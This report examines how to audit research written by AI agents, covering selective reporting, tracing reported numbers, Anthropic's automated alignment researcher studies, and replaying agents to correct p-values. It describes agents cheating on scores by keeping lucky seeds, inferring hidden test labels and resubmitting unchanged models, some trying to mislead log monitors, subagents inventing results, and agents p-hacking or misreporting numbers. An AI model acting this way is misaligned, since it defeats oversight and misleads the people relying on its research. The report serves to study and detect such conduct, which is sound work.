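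One of the graders, David Africa, wrote that the personas paper's results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". Kirgis and colleagues examined the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved to their project repositories. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story. The agents had begun with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. In the personas project, the agent gave up its planned headline finding after an early test did not support it. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's headline claim.

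This surprised the researchers. Before the experiment, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected an agent to cherry-pick results or search for a significant one.

Africa's complaint may still be fair, because an agent can make choices after seeing the data without hiding anything. The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours evaluating three methods, but it ended its exploration after five hours, having seen some positive results from the first method. It ignored the other two, so there were no discarded runs of them to find. A reviewer would have to compare the agent's plan with what it did, and the trace log contains both.

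The agent working on the tabular question tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours and argued that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". The abandoned attempts are the evidence for a negative claim like this one, so a reader needs to know how thoroughly the agent tested each. Nguyen could see the weakness from the paper because it described the failed attempts.

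Some events were visible only in the logs. For example, when a replication seemed to reverse the negative finding, the agent rightly checked the statistics and found an error. This one case doesn't show that the agent checked only unwelcome results, but a reviewer could look for that pattern in the logs.

Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which a subagent, a helper to which the main agent had delegated work, invented or misrepresented results. The main agent had instructions to double-check its subagents' work, and it caught all five cases before the final draft. Readers of the papers don't need to know this, but it matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the system with unsupervised research, because another main agent might miss one.

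Two clean papers are weak evidence about agents in general. Even if 78% of agent-written papers concealed experiments, two papers picked at random would both be clean about 5% of the time. A rerun of the tabular project with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also ended in an honest negative result, but it addressed the same question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that reading logs involves judgment and that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than others. Outsiders can check their reading of only one project in detail, because they withheld the detailed logs of the other, which was based on a human paper that was still unpublished.

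Kirgis and colleagues also point out that a developer can submit many agent-written papers to a conference and announce only the accepted ones. Even if the logs of an accepted paper were complete and accurate, readers would still overestimate how reliably the system produces good research.

The logs supported the opposite verdict in InnovationEval, the Epoch AI test in which agents submitted the best of many near-identical runs with little or no disclosure. Its agents had to discover a training technique comparable to one in a recent human-written paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, the transcripts show that the agents knew they were selecting the best runs. These agents may have reported selectively because they had a score to maximise rather than an open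 question to answer, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

### Tracing reported numbers to the files

Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that agents also report real numbers from the wrong experiment. They found this in papers from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of open scientific problems, for which nine agents each wrote 15 papers. The organisers released each agent's working directory, including its code, logs and result files. The benchmark's judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had found that only 21 of the 135 papers met the integrity standard.

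The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 of these papers. An annotator saw each number in context, along with the three best-matching entries from the agent's result files, and could open other files. A second annotator independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94% of them.

Of the 256 numbers in the sample, 45 were excluded because they were settings rather than results, or were not claims at all. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the right source, 47 came from the wrong source, and 6 had no source in the files. The sample deliberately included many numbers that were easy to trace. After adjustment for this, the results from the final group of papers imply that about a third of reported numbers lacked a correct source.

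The wrong numbers were often close to the right ones. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its new method, but that value belonged to the baseline. Another presented the value for a single seed as an average over three. In another case, a reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds. A number missing from the logs was not necessarily invented, since an agent may have computed it while writing and never saved it.

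Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that traces numbers without using a language model. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the entry's labels and file name:

score = shared words / √(distinct words in both × words around the reported number).

If the passage has 10 relevant words, the entry has 6, and they share 4, together they contain 12 distinct words. The score is 4 / √(12 × 10), or about 0.37.

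The program then repeats the search with ten slightly altered numbers, which range from 0.4573 to 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. It certifies the reported number only if that number scores at least 0.12 and outscores all ten altered numbers. This guards against chance matches in files full of similar values.

In one paper, an entropy of 0.8749 passed after matching an entry labelled as half-chain entropy in bits, with a score of 0.38. A result of 0.1000 in another passage matched 24 entries, but the program did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11.

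The program certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and the annotators had traced 78 of those 85 to the right source. It left many good numbers uncertified, including 19 of 31 in the final group of papers. A journal that treated every uncertified number as false would be wrong about most of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognised 95% of the good numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 bad ones, while the program accepted 7. In a comparison on numbers not used to tune the methods, 51 of the 52 that both accepted were good.

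Agents' record-keeping varied widely. On average, the program certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8–17% for the other seven agents. Opus 5.5 was among those seven, even though the benchmark's judge gave it a high integrity score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the judge looked at a few headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 usually got right. They recommend that agents insert numbers into papers directly from labelled result files instead of retyping them, which would prevent most of the errors they found.

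### How often the judge found selective reporting

Papers failed 52% of the benchmark judge's checks on whether the paper matched the code, 38% of its checks on whether numbers could be traced, and only 5% of its checks for selective reporting. Typical failures included a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and one that claimed ten seeds when the agent had run nine.

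The judge flagged only 5% of cases, so its false-alarm rate can't be near the 27% in Luo and colleagues' experiment, and its flags may be more trustworthy. But its detection rate is unknown because nobody independently established which of these papers contained selectively reported results. The judge also worked from the files each agent left behind, and an agent that overwrote the results of a bad run may have left no evidence of it.

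Whether a paper passes also depends on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers using the same criteria but different software. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas the official judge had passed 6. A journal that relied on a single AI auditor might therefore reject a paper that another auditor would pass on the same records.

### Which faults need the abandoned runs

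Most of the faults in these studies can be found in the records of the reported work.

| Fault | What a reviewer needs | Are abandoned runs needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The best of many runs presented as typical | A ledger with the scores of all runs | Yes |
| A broad negative claim based on weak attempts | Code and results for the failed attempts | Yes, unless the paper describes them fully |
| Test data leaked into training, or only part of the test data used | Code and data of the reported run | No |
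| A number from the wrong experiment | Labelled result files for the reported experiment | No, except to find where the number came from |
| An easy benchmark chosen at the planning stage | The agent's instructions and planning log | No |
| A promising method planned but never tried | The plan and the log of what followed | No, because there are none |

A reviewer with only the reported run's code, result files and logs could have caught the mismatched training length, the made-up test data and the baseline's fidelity score. Requiring only those files would demand much less of developers than requiring the complete record. It would also cover the kinds of fault that the judge in *Into the Unknown* found most often, although selective reporting may look rare there partly because it is harder to see.

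If a paper claims an average over ten seeds but the agent ran only nine, the records behind that average are enough to expose the error. If the agent ran ten, dropped the worst and correctly reported an average over nine, every number would match its source, so a reviewer would have to know about the tenth run to detect the omission.

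## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers: what was recorded and what was reported

In 2026 Anthropic published two studies in which AI agents did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. In both, the agents made many attempts to raise a numerical score, and the headline figure came from the best attempt. Anthropic therefore faced the same problem as the company in the earlier 200-configuration example, and handled it much better in the second study than in the first.

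### April: nine agents and one score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave their agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. It stands in for the future problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's announcement of 14 April 2026, *Automated Alignment Researchers*.

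The score was the "performance gap recovered":

(accuracy of the trained strong model − accuracy of the weak model) / (accuracy of the strong model trained on correct labels − accuracy of the weak model).

In an example with invented figures, the weak model gets 60% of the test questions right, and the strong model would get 80% after training on correct labels. A score of 0.23 would then mean 64.6% accuracy, and a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4%. In the headline result, two of the researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

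The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues do not give the total, so readers cannot tell how many tries it took to reach 0.97. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring in effect turned their test set into a validation set. They found that capping submissions prevented cheating only if the cap was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours.

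The agents cheated in several ways. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out some hidden test labels from the scores they received, and found patterns in the mathematics and coding data that revealed answers. The researchers had predicted none of this. They don't report how often agents cheated, so it is unclear how much cheating contributed to the scores.

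Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding, and the other worked only on mathematics. They also took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's production training. It improved the result by 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they did not get a strong enough signal out of the base model. Even a complete record of the 800 hours would not have revealed this failure, because it appeared only when the method was tried in production training.

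A partial record exists. The agents posted their findings to a shared forum and saved snapshots of their code, and Anthropic stored both where no agent could delete them by accident. Wen and colleagues hope that such logs, with every negative result and dead end, will help train future agents and save other researchers from repeating failures. The 800 hours exclude many earlier development runs and the work of a second team of nine agents, which had no assigned research directions and did worse.

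### August: a description frozen before every result

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes.

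The score on each benchmark was the percentage by which training closed the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem.

Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, including the reasoning, training objective, data, settings and at least five related works. The system froze this text under a permanent identifier and later attached it word for word to the result, so the agent could not change its explanation to suit the score.

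Software monitors then reviewed the method. One of them, itself Claude Opus 4.8, read the code to check that the method used no benchmark data and no training text from the agent or any larger model. Another rejected the method if its description differed materially from the code or left out something a reader would need to repeat the run. Any edit to the code required a new approval, and the evaluator scored only approved code.

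The evaluator ran under a separate user account and returned only overall figures. The April agents had submitted predictions, which let them work out labels. The August agents submitted trained models and never saw a test question. Each result then went to a shared forum with a snapshot of the code, and a leaderboard ranked all the scored methods.

The frozen description resembles the registration of a clinical trial, except that it fixes only the method and leaves the claim open. It stops an agent from passing off one method as another or inventing a rationale afterwards, but someone could still freeze 150 descriptions and report the method that scores best.

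### Who checked the agents' logs

After each run, a monitor scanned the trace logs, including the agents' reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones in full. Chen and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), which they excluded. In 26 of the 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky resubmission, and none became a reported method.

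A run ledger with a digital fingerprint of each model would have been enough to reveal the 26 resubmissions, because the same fingerprint would have appeared twice. Finding the other cases required the code or the agents' reasoning.

The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, since the study gives no estimate of how many cases the monitor missed. If it missed a third, as Luo and colleagues' auditor did with post-hoc selection, there would be about 58 cases, or 3.6%. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues warn that a future agent might try harder to avoid detection.

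The project also included methods beyond the 1,601. In a side experiment on jailbreaks, agents proposed 1,188 methods, of which 453 received a score and 405 passed the checks on side effects. Two week-long runs on larger models scored another 567. These three experiments alone add up to more than 1,601, so the cheating rate cannot cover everything the agents did. A leaderboard is also an incomplete list of attempts, since 735 of the jailbreak proposals never received a score.

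### How much the best of 150 overstates

Chen and colleagues point out that the agents' best result on each problem is biased upwards, because it is the maximum of noisy scores from roughly 150 methods. They do not estimate the size of the bias, but a rough calculation is possible.

The largest of 150 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.65 standard errors above the centre, compared with 1.87 for 20 draws. The deception problem had three benchmarks. Suppose each had 200 questions, roughly the study's average, and the untrained model got half of them right. A method that closes 82% of the gap, as the reported one did, then gets 91% right. The standard error of one benchmark score is

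√(0.91 × 0.09 / 200) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points.

This is 4.0% of the 50-point gap. Combining three independent benchmarks reduces it to 4.0 / √3 ≈ 2.3%. If all 150 methods were equally good, the best would look about 6 points better than it is (2.65 × 2.3), so its true figure would be closer to 76% than 82%.

The real bias is probably smaller. The agents' methods improved during the run, so most of the 150 had no chance of winning. If only 20 had a realistic chance, the bias would be about 4 points, and it would shrink further because every method was tested on the same questions. However, the calculation leaves out luck in training. Repeating the winning method with a new seed will produce a somewhat different model, and probably a slightly worse one on average.

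A bias of this size would not overturn the comparison with people. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours on each proposed method, and six of them worked on deception. Anthropic says its agents' best method for deception did 20% better than the best human proposal, a lead of roughly 14 to 20 points, depending on how one reads the percentage. Luck also raises the score of the best of six human proposals, by about 1.27 standard errors, so chance would explain only about 3 points of the agents' lead. A bigger problem is that the agents could test and revise their ideas while the people could not, which is why Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

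Anthropic also repeated the deception search several times, and the searches closed 85% of the gap on average. The reported search closed 82%, which suggests that Anthropic did not pick its luckiest one. But each search's score was the best of many, so averaging the scores does not remove the bias from selecting the best result within each search.

### Testing the winners on something new

The study used two further tests to deal with this bias. The first was a held-out benchmark for each problem, which the agents never saw. For all ten problems, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this benchmark. The second was Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the conversation.

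Chen and colleagues took the top methods on each leaderboard, chose the one that did best on the held-out benchmark, and tested it with Petri. They acknowledge that the held-out benchmark is therefore no longer an independent test of the chosen method. They did not use Petri to choose the method, so its scores are free of this selection bias. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length.

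For two problems, Chen and colleagues also ran Petri on lower-ranked methods from the leaderboard, with 100 conversations for each. Petri's scale runs from 1 to 10, and lower scores are safer.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom (1st percentile) | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
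| Reported method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The reported method for deception clearly improved on the untrained model but was no better than a method from the middle of the leaderboard. Chance may explain some of this, because a method that tops a list partly by luck should do less well on a new test. Chen and colleagues suggest three other explanations. There may be nothing more to learn from the benchmarks beyond a certain point, small models may not be able to get much safer, or gains may continue too slowly to detect with four methods per problem.

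Without the result for the middling method, a reader would have seen a fall from 7.5 to 5.7 and probably attributed it to the long search. Retesting a few runs from the middle of the ledger was enough to correct that impression.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 ways to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri could not also provide the protection of an untouched test.

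### What the summaries left out

Each method also had to pass a check on general ability. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude found fixes for all ten problems "without degrading capabilities", but the paper's appendix shows that scores on a test of instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every drop was within the margin of error, though at these sample sizes the check generally detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If the changes were due to chance and independent of one another, all ten scores would fall only about once in 1,000 times. But the ten results share test questions and in some cases the same untrained model, so they are weaker evidence of a real decline than that figure suggests.

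In the Anthropic blog post *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner write that the reported method "preserves general capability". In the paper, they write "largely preserves" and drop "reliably" from the title. A reader can check the claim about general capability against the full results of the reported methods, without records of abandoned runs.

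The rejected runs were more useful in the two experiments that each lasted a week. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the best method that passed all the checks scored 21.61, while a rejected one scored 48.02. The rejected model was much safer on most measures, but it refused more harmless requests. Every method that scored between the two failed for the same reason. A report with only the winner would not have shown how much of the available safety gain came with a loss of helpfulness.

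The winning model only just passed the check on refusals. When agents submit hundreds of models, some will pass by chance, so a developer can select a lucky pass just as they can select a lucky score. Measuring the winner's refusals again on fresh prompts would be an easy way to test whether it passed by chance.

### What outsiders can check

Both studies link to public code. SourcePulse's *automated-w2s-research*, a summary of the April repository, lists datasets, baseline methods, the research agent and a dashboard with a leaderboard for new experiments. The repository's stored results are for the baselines, according to Edge's *Sandbox for Automated Weak-to-Strong AI Alignment Research* (2026), a machine-written summary. The August paper labels its link "Code and benchmarks", and Anthropic describes the release as the research harness, the software that runs the agents. None of these descriptions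 mentions the original agents' trace logs, the original leaderboards with their code, or the excluded runs.

If the descriptions are complete, outsiders can repeat this kind of research but cannot inspect the original attempts.

| Claim in the August study | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| The reported method makes a small model less deceptive | Largely. The paper prints the method's description, and the benchmarks and Petri are public, but the description leaves some settings to the agent's code |
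| The winner came from about 150 attempts | Partly. A chart shows the score of each method in order, but a reader would need the original leaderboard to connect a point with its code |
| The agents described their methods before seeing results | No. Anthropic's own system froze the descriptions, and the paper mentions no copy held by anyone else |
| The agents cheated in 2.4% of cases | No. This would take the trace logs |

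The chart is valuable because it shows the number of attempts and the spread of their scores. Anthropic could make it much more useful by publishing the same points as a table, with each method's frozen description and what happened to it. Anthropic could also give an outside party a cryptographic hash of each description before training starts. It could then keep the descriptions private until later, when reviewers could use the hashes to confirm that they were written before training.

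### Mistakes that a complete record would not reveal

The August agents worked on problems with ready-made benchmarks. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, is about research that is harder to judge. It argues that agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong case that a new AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

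The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is inferring from a test result how a model will behave in the real world. Researchers can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. If people misjudge these substitutes, agents trained on human approval will learn to make mistakes that people accept. The remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice.

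Another such task is combining many results. Suppose ten papers each support the claim that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 million. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 1 in 5. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make this problem worse, because copies of one model have the same training and may miss the same errors.

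The August study has some of this overlap. Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, searched the logs for cheating, and acted as auditor and judge in Petri. If they misidentify deception in the same way, several checks could fail together. The public benchmarks provide some independent evidence, though language models grade some of those too.

Chen and colleagues reply that their kind of research is comparatively safe to automate because it tests fixes against benchmarks chosen in advance instead of relying on open-ended human judgment. This is a good answer to the worry about flattering a human judge, but someone still has to choose the benchmarks, and another of the study's experiments shows how much depends on that choice. When agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection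 benchmarks the results were 2.0% and −11.9%, the negative figure meaning that the model got worse. A complete and accurate record of that search could still have left a reviewer believing that the model had become much harder to manipulate.

Complete records would still help with parts of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a test file "scheming_test.py", which could alert the model that it is being tested. A reviewer with the code could spot the file name, but only if they thought to look. Records from all ten papers in the example could also show that each relied on the same test, or that an agent had dropped an experiment that contradicted the shared assumption, but they could not show whether the assumption was true.

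More material also gives reviewers more to read, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that reviewers under pressure to get through large volumes of AI-generated work will miss more errors. Chen and colleagues' trace logs were already too long for a language model to read in one go, so their monitor split each log into pieces and summarised them. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent write a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from those papers alone, to test how much they had preserved. This could save people a great deal of reading, but if the original papers left out failed experiments, the new ones would too, unless the first agent also had the abandoned runs.

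## Rerunning the agent instead of reading its history

An AI agent can start a project again with no memory of its first attempt, which a human researcher can't do. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to measure selective reporting without reading the agent's logs. They rerun the agent many times on altered data, count how often it chooses the same analysis, and use that count to correct its reported p-value. If this works, an outside reviewer might not need the record of abandoned runs.

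### How often agents find effects that do not exist

To measure the problem, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated a trial of an employment-support programme with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, such as earnings and psychological distress, after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any of them. In the prompt, the researchers asked the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study and let it choose the outcome, the participants to include and the exact regression.

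A test chosen in advance would come out significant in about 5% of such datasets. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol reported a significant effect in 98% and 88% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 74% and 54%. Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would produce a significant result about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸), so the three agents above that rate were probably trying different subgroups or regressions as well.

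A reviewer who checked only the final code would find little wrong with it. When the researchers applied the analyses Luna had chosen to new data with no effect, they gave significant results 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

Whether an agent p-hacks, or searches for significant results, also depends on how someone asks. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the data from four published studies that found no effect. According to *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying the practice, the agents refused when openly asked for significant results and called the request misconduct. They complied when asked for an upper-bound estimate, to be found by trying alternatives and reporting the most significant result.

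Sonnet 5.5 was similarly inconsistent. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, it refused to lead with the most compelling of about 30 results because that would overstate the evidence. But it reported a significant effect in three quarters of the simulated trials. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an agent that behaved well in one project will behave well in the next.

### Replay, step by step

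The method has five steps.

1. The agent analyses the full data, reports a p-value, and states which hypothesis it tested and which statistical model it used.
2. A program draws many random subsamples of the data, such as 200 of the 2,000 participants, and runs the agent's saved analysis code on each.
3. The program sorts the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is at least as small as the reported one, and an unfavourable group.
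4. A fresh copy of the agent receives the original prompt with one subsample and chooses its own analysis. Only then does it see a description of the original analysis and judge whether the two are the same. This step is repeated for many subsamples in both groups.
5. The researchers divide the agent's chance of choosing the original analysis on favourable data by its chance of choosing it overall.

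The result is the selection multiplier. A value of 1 means the agent chose the analysis equally often whether or not its result looked good, while a value of 3 means the agent was three times as likely to choose it when the result looked good.

Sorting the subsamples first saves a lot of money because running the saved code costs much less than replaying the agent. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code took to run.

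The altered data also have to look genuine. In early tests, agents noticed that the sample size in the documentation did not match the data and spent time trying to reconcile them, so Gunsilius and colleagues updated the documentation for each subsample. They also made sure no participant appeared twice in a subsample, since an agent might react to duplicates.

### Why the multiplier corrects the p-value

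Let q be the analysis the agent reported and u its p-value. If someone had chosen q in advance and there were no effect, the chance of a p-value of u or less would be u. But the agent chose q after seeing the data, so the relevant chance is that of a p-value this small among the datasets on which the agent reports q. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(p ≤ u | agent reports q) = Pr(p ≤ u) × Pr(agent reports q | p ≤ u) / Pr(agent reports q).

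The first term on the right is u, and the fraction after it is the selection multiplier. The corrected p-value is therefore the reported p-value times the multiplier.

A simple case confirms this. Suppose an agent reports an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value. It reports half of all analyses, but 97.5% of those with a p-value of 0.05 or less. The multiplier is 0.975 / 0.5 = 1.95, which turns a p-value of 0.05 into 0.0975. Calculating the error rate directly gives the same answer.

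In practice, replay estimates two frequencies. Write a₁ for the share of replays that choose q in the favourable group and a₀ for the share in the unfavourable group. The statistic is

corrected p = u × a₁ / [u × a₁ + (1 − u) × a₀].

The denominator is the overall chance of choosing q. It weights the groups by their natural shares when there is no effect, u and 1 − u, rather than by the number of replays the researchers run for each.

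Gunsilius and colleagues applied this to survey data from 46 countries on immigration and support for the welfare state. Luna reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed, with p = 0.0123. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%). Its overall chance of choosing the analysis was then

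0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064 ≈ 0.065.

The multiplier is 0.158 / 0.065, or 2.42 using the unrounded values, and the corrected p-value is about 0.030, so the finding remained significant. If the agent had reported p = 0.03 with the same multiplier, the corrected value would have been about 0.073, above the usual threshold.

### What happens to false and true findings

Gunsilius and colleagues tested the correction on Luna's findings, using 240 replays for most and 640 for those in the first row below. They counted a finding as significant only if the upper confidence limit of its corrected p-value was below 0.05.

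| Data | Significant by the agent's own p-value | Significant after replay | Significant with a test chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98% | 5% | About 5% |
| Real studies with a shuffled or invented treatment | 97% | 6% | About 5% |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49% | 79% |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 88% | 99% |

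The correction removes nearly all the excess false findings, but also some true ones. For the smaller effect, replay confirmed about half of the agent's findings. Part of the loss came from the agent's choices, since in 12 of 99 datasets it picked an outcome the programme had not affected.

Fresh data would have worked better than replaying the agent. When the researchers ran the agent's chosen analyses on new datasets with the same effect, 68% of the results were significant, and this required no replays. A reviewer who can get new data of the same size should probably use them. Replay is most valuable when nobody can collect more data, as with a historical survey.

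The method also produced no estimate for 19 of the 99 findings in the trial with no effect, because the agent did not choose the original analysis in any of the replays. The researchers treated these findings as not significant.

### Why a list of the agent's tests is not enough

Gunsilius and colleagues argue that a reviewer with a complete run ledger cannot use the simpler correction of multiplying the p-value by the number of tests the agent ran, because the agent chose those tests after seeing the data. The standard guarantee requires a list of tests fixed beforehand that includes every analysis the agent might have reported if the data had come out differently. This is the forking-paths problem again, but here the researchers could observe the paths the agent would have taken.

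On the minimum-wage data, which cover 410 fast-food restaurants, Sol reported a p-value of 0.027. It counted 26 analyses that it had run and raised the p-value to 0.70 to account for them. On subsamples of the data, it counted anywhere from 6 to 194 analyses. Between 25% and 36% of the replays chose an analysis that was not among the original 26, so even a complete record of the first session would have omitted many of the relevant alternatives.

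A longer list does not solve the problem. The replays chose 129 distinct analyses, and multiplying 0.027 by just 38 already gives a value above 1. The original list was therefore too short to guarantee the error rate, even though correcting for its length already made the finding non-significant. Replay gave a corrected value of 0.053 because it adjusts only for how strongly the agent's choice of this analysis depended on the result.

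This is a good reason not to calculate a corrected p-value from a run ledger, but the record can still show a reviewer that selection took place. In the immigration project, Luna's log showed that it had run the same regression on six outcomes and picked the one with "the clearest negative estimate". It had also described the search as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". That remark alone would have misled a reviewer, but the six regressions would have shown that the p-value needed correcting. Multiplying it by six would have given 0.074, though, a much harsher correction than replay, which gave 0.030.

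Saved code alone would often have omitted the search. In the minimum-wage project, 98% of the replayed agents ran an analysis directly in the terminal before writing any script.

Agents' own corrections do not solve the problem either. In the simulated trial, Sol, Sonnet and Opus corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, typically counting more than 300 tests. But none of the four agents ever gave the corrected value as the p-value of its chosen finding.

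### When the conclusion goes beyond the estimates

Replay corrects one p-value, but an agent can also mislead readers about what a whole set of estimates shows. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which the agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each tested 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that human research teams had already analysed.

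With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded in 10% of its runs that the evidence supported the hypothesis. When it was instructed to look for supporting results, that share rose to 90%, although the spread of its estimates hardly changed. The agent had left out its rule for turning estimates into a conclusion. Codex's conclusions did not reverse in this way.

Under neutral instructions, Claude Code produced 53 estimates per run on average, and about 77% of its confidence intervals included zero. The biased instructions barely changed the estimates, so a reader with the full list could have seen that the support was weak, whatever the agent concluded. A run ledger would be much more useful here than replay. Requiring the agent to register a decision rule before seeing the estimates would also help.

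Telling the agents to start from an anti-immigration view had much less effect. Alizadeh and colleagues found that it changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. Luna's immigration result fits this pattern, since the finding was negative even though the prompt came from a pro-immigration think tank. Reviewers should worry more about an instruction to find support than about a stated political view, at least with these agents.

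### What replay takes for granted

The correction assumes that the human's instructions did not depend on the data. If a developer reads the first result, rewords the prompt and tries again, replaying the final prompt won't detect that selection. It also won't detect that a developer started 20 projects and published one. A reviewer would still need a list of the sessions the developer launched and the prompts it used, though this would be much shorter than a list of every run.

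The agent's choice must also depend on the results in roughly the same way in a small subsample as in the full data, or at least no less strongly. This condition could fail if a faint pattern influences the agent's choice with 2,000 participants but disappears with 200. More replays would not fix the resulting error, because they would only measure the agent's behaviour on small samples more precisely. The method also needs independent units to sample, such as people or whole countries, so it does not cover time series.

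Gunsilius and colleagues call another assumption "trust your agent". The code must do what the agent claims, and the agent must describe its analysis truthfully and correctly recognise when a replay has chosen the same analysis. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* that, compared with chatbots, agents eliminated almost all the failures in which a script crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran and returned a wrong value. Replay would run the same faulty code on every subsample. To find the fault, a reviewer would need the code of the reported analysis, but not the abandoned runs.

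The reviewer also needs the same version of the agent, with the same tools and settings, because a newer model can behave very differently. In an earlier experiment that Gunsilius and colleagues repeated, 13 of 18 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents with an anti-immigration persona reported significant negative effects, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona reported significant positive ones. With Sonnet 5.5, none of the 40 agents reported a significant result that matched its persona. If a company withdraws a model before anyone has replayed it, nobody can measure its multiplier, but a reviewer could still read a log.

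*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers who use language models to label data preregister their studies for the next model, because they can't tune their prompts to a model they don't yet have.

### Could it work for week-long training experiments?

Full replay looks too expensive for an AI company's largest projects. Repeating the agents' work in Anthropic's April study would cost about $18,000 each time, or about $4.3 million for 240 repetitions. With enough hardware, the company could run the replays at the same time, so cost is a bigger obstacle than delay.

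Even a reviewer who can pay for the replays might not get an estimate. A regression on a fixed dataset has a limited number of sensible versions, so a replayed agent will sometimes choose the same one. But an agent that is free to invent training methods may never invent the same method twice. The reviewer would then have spent $4.3 million on replays that contain no matches and so provide no estimate.

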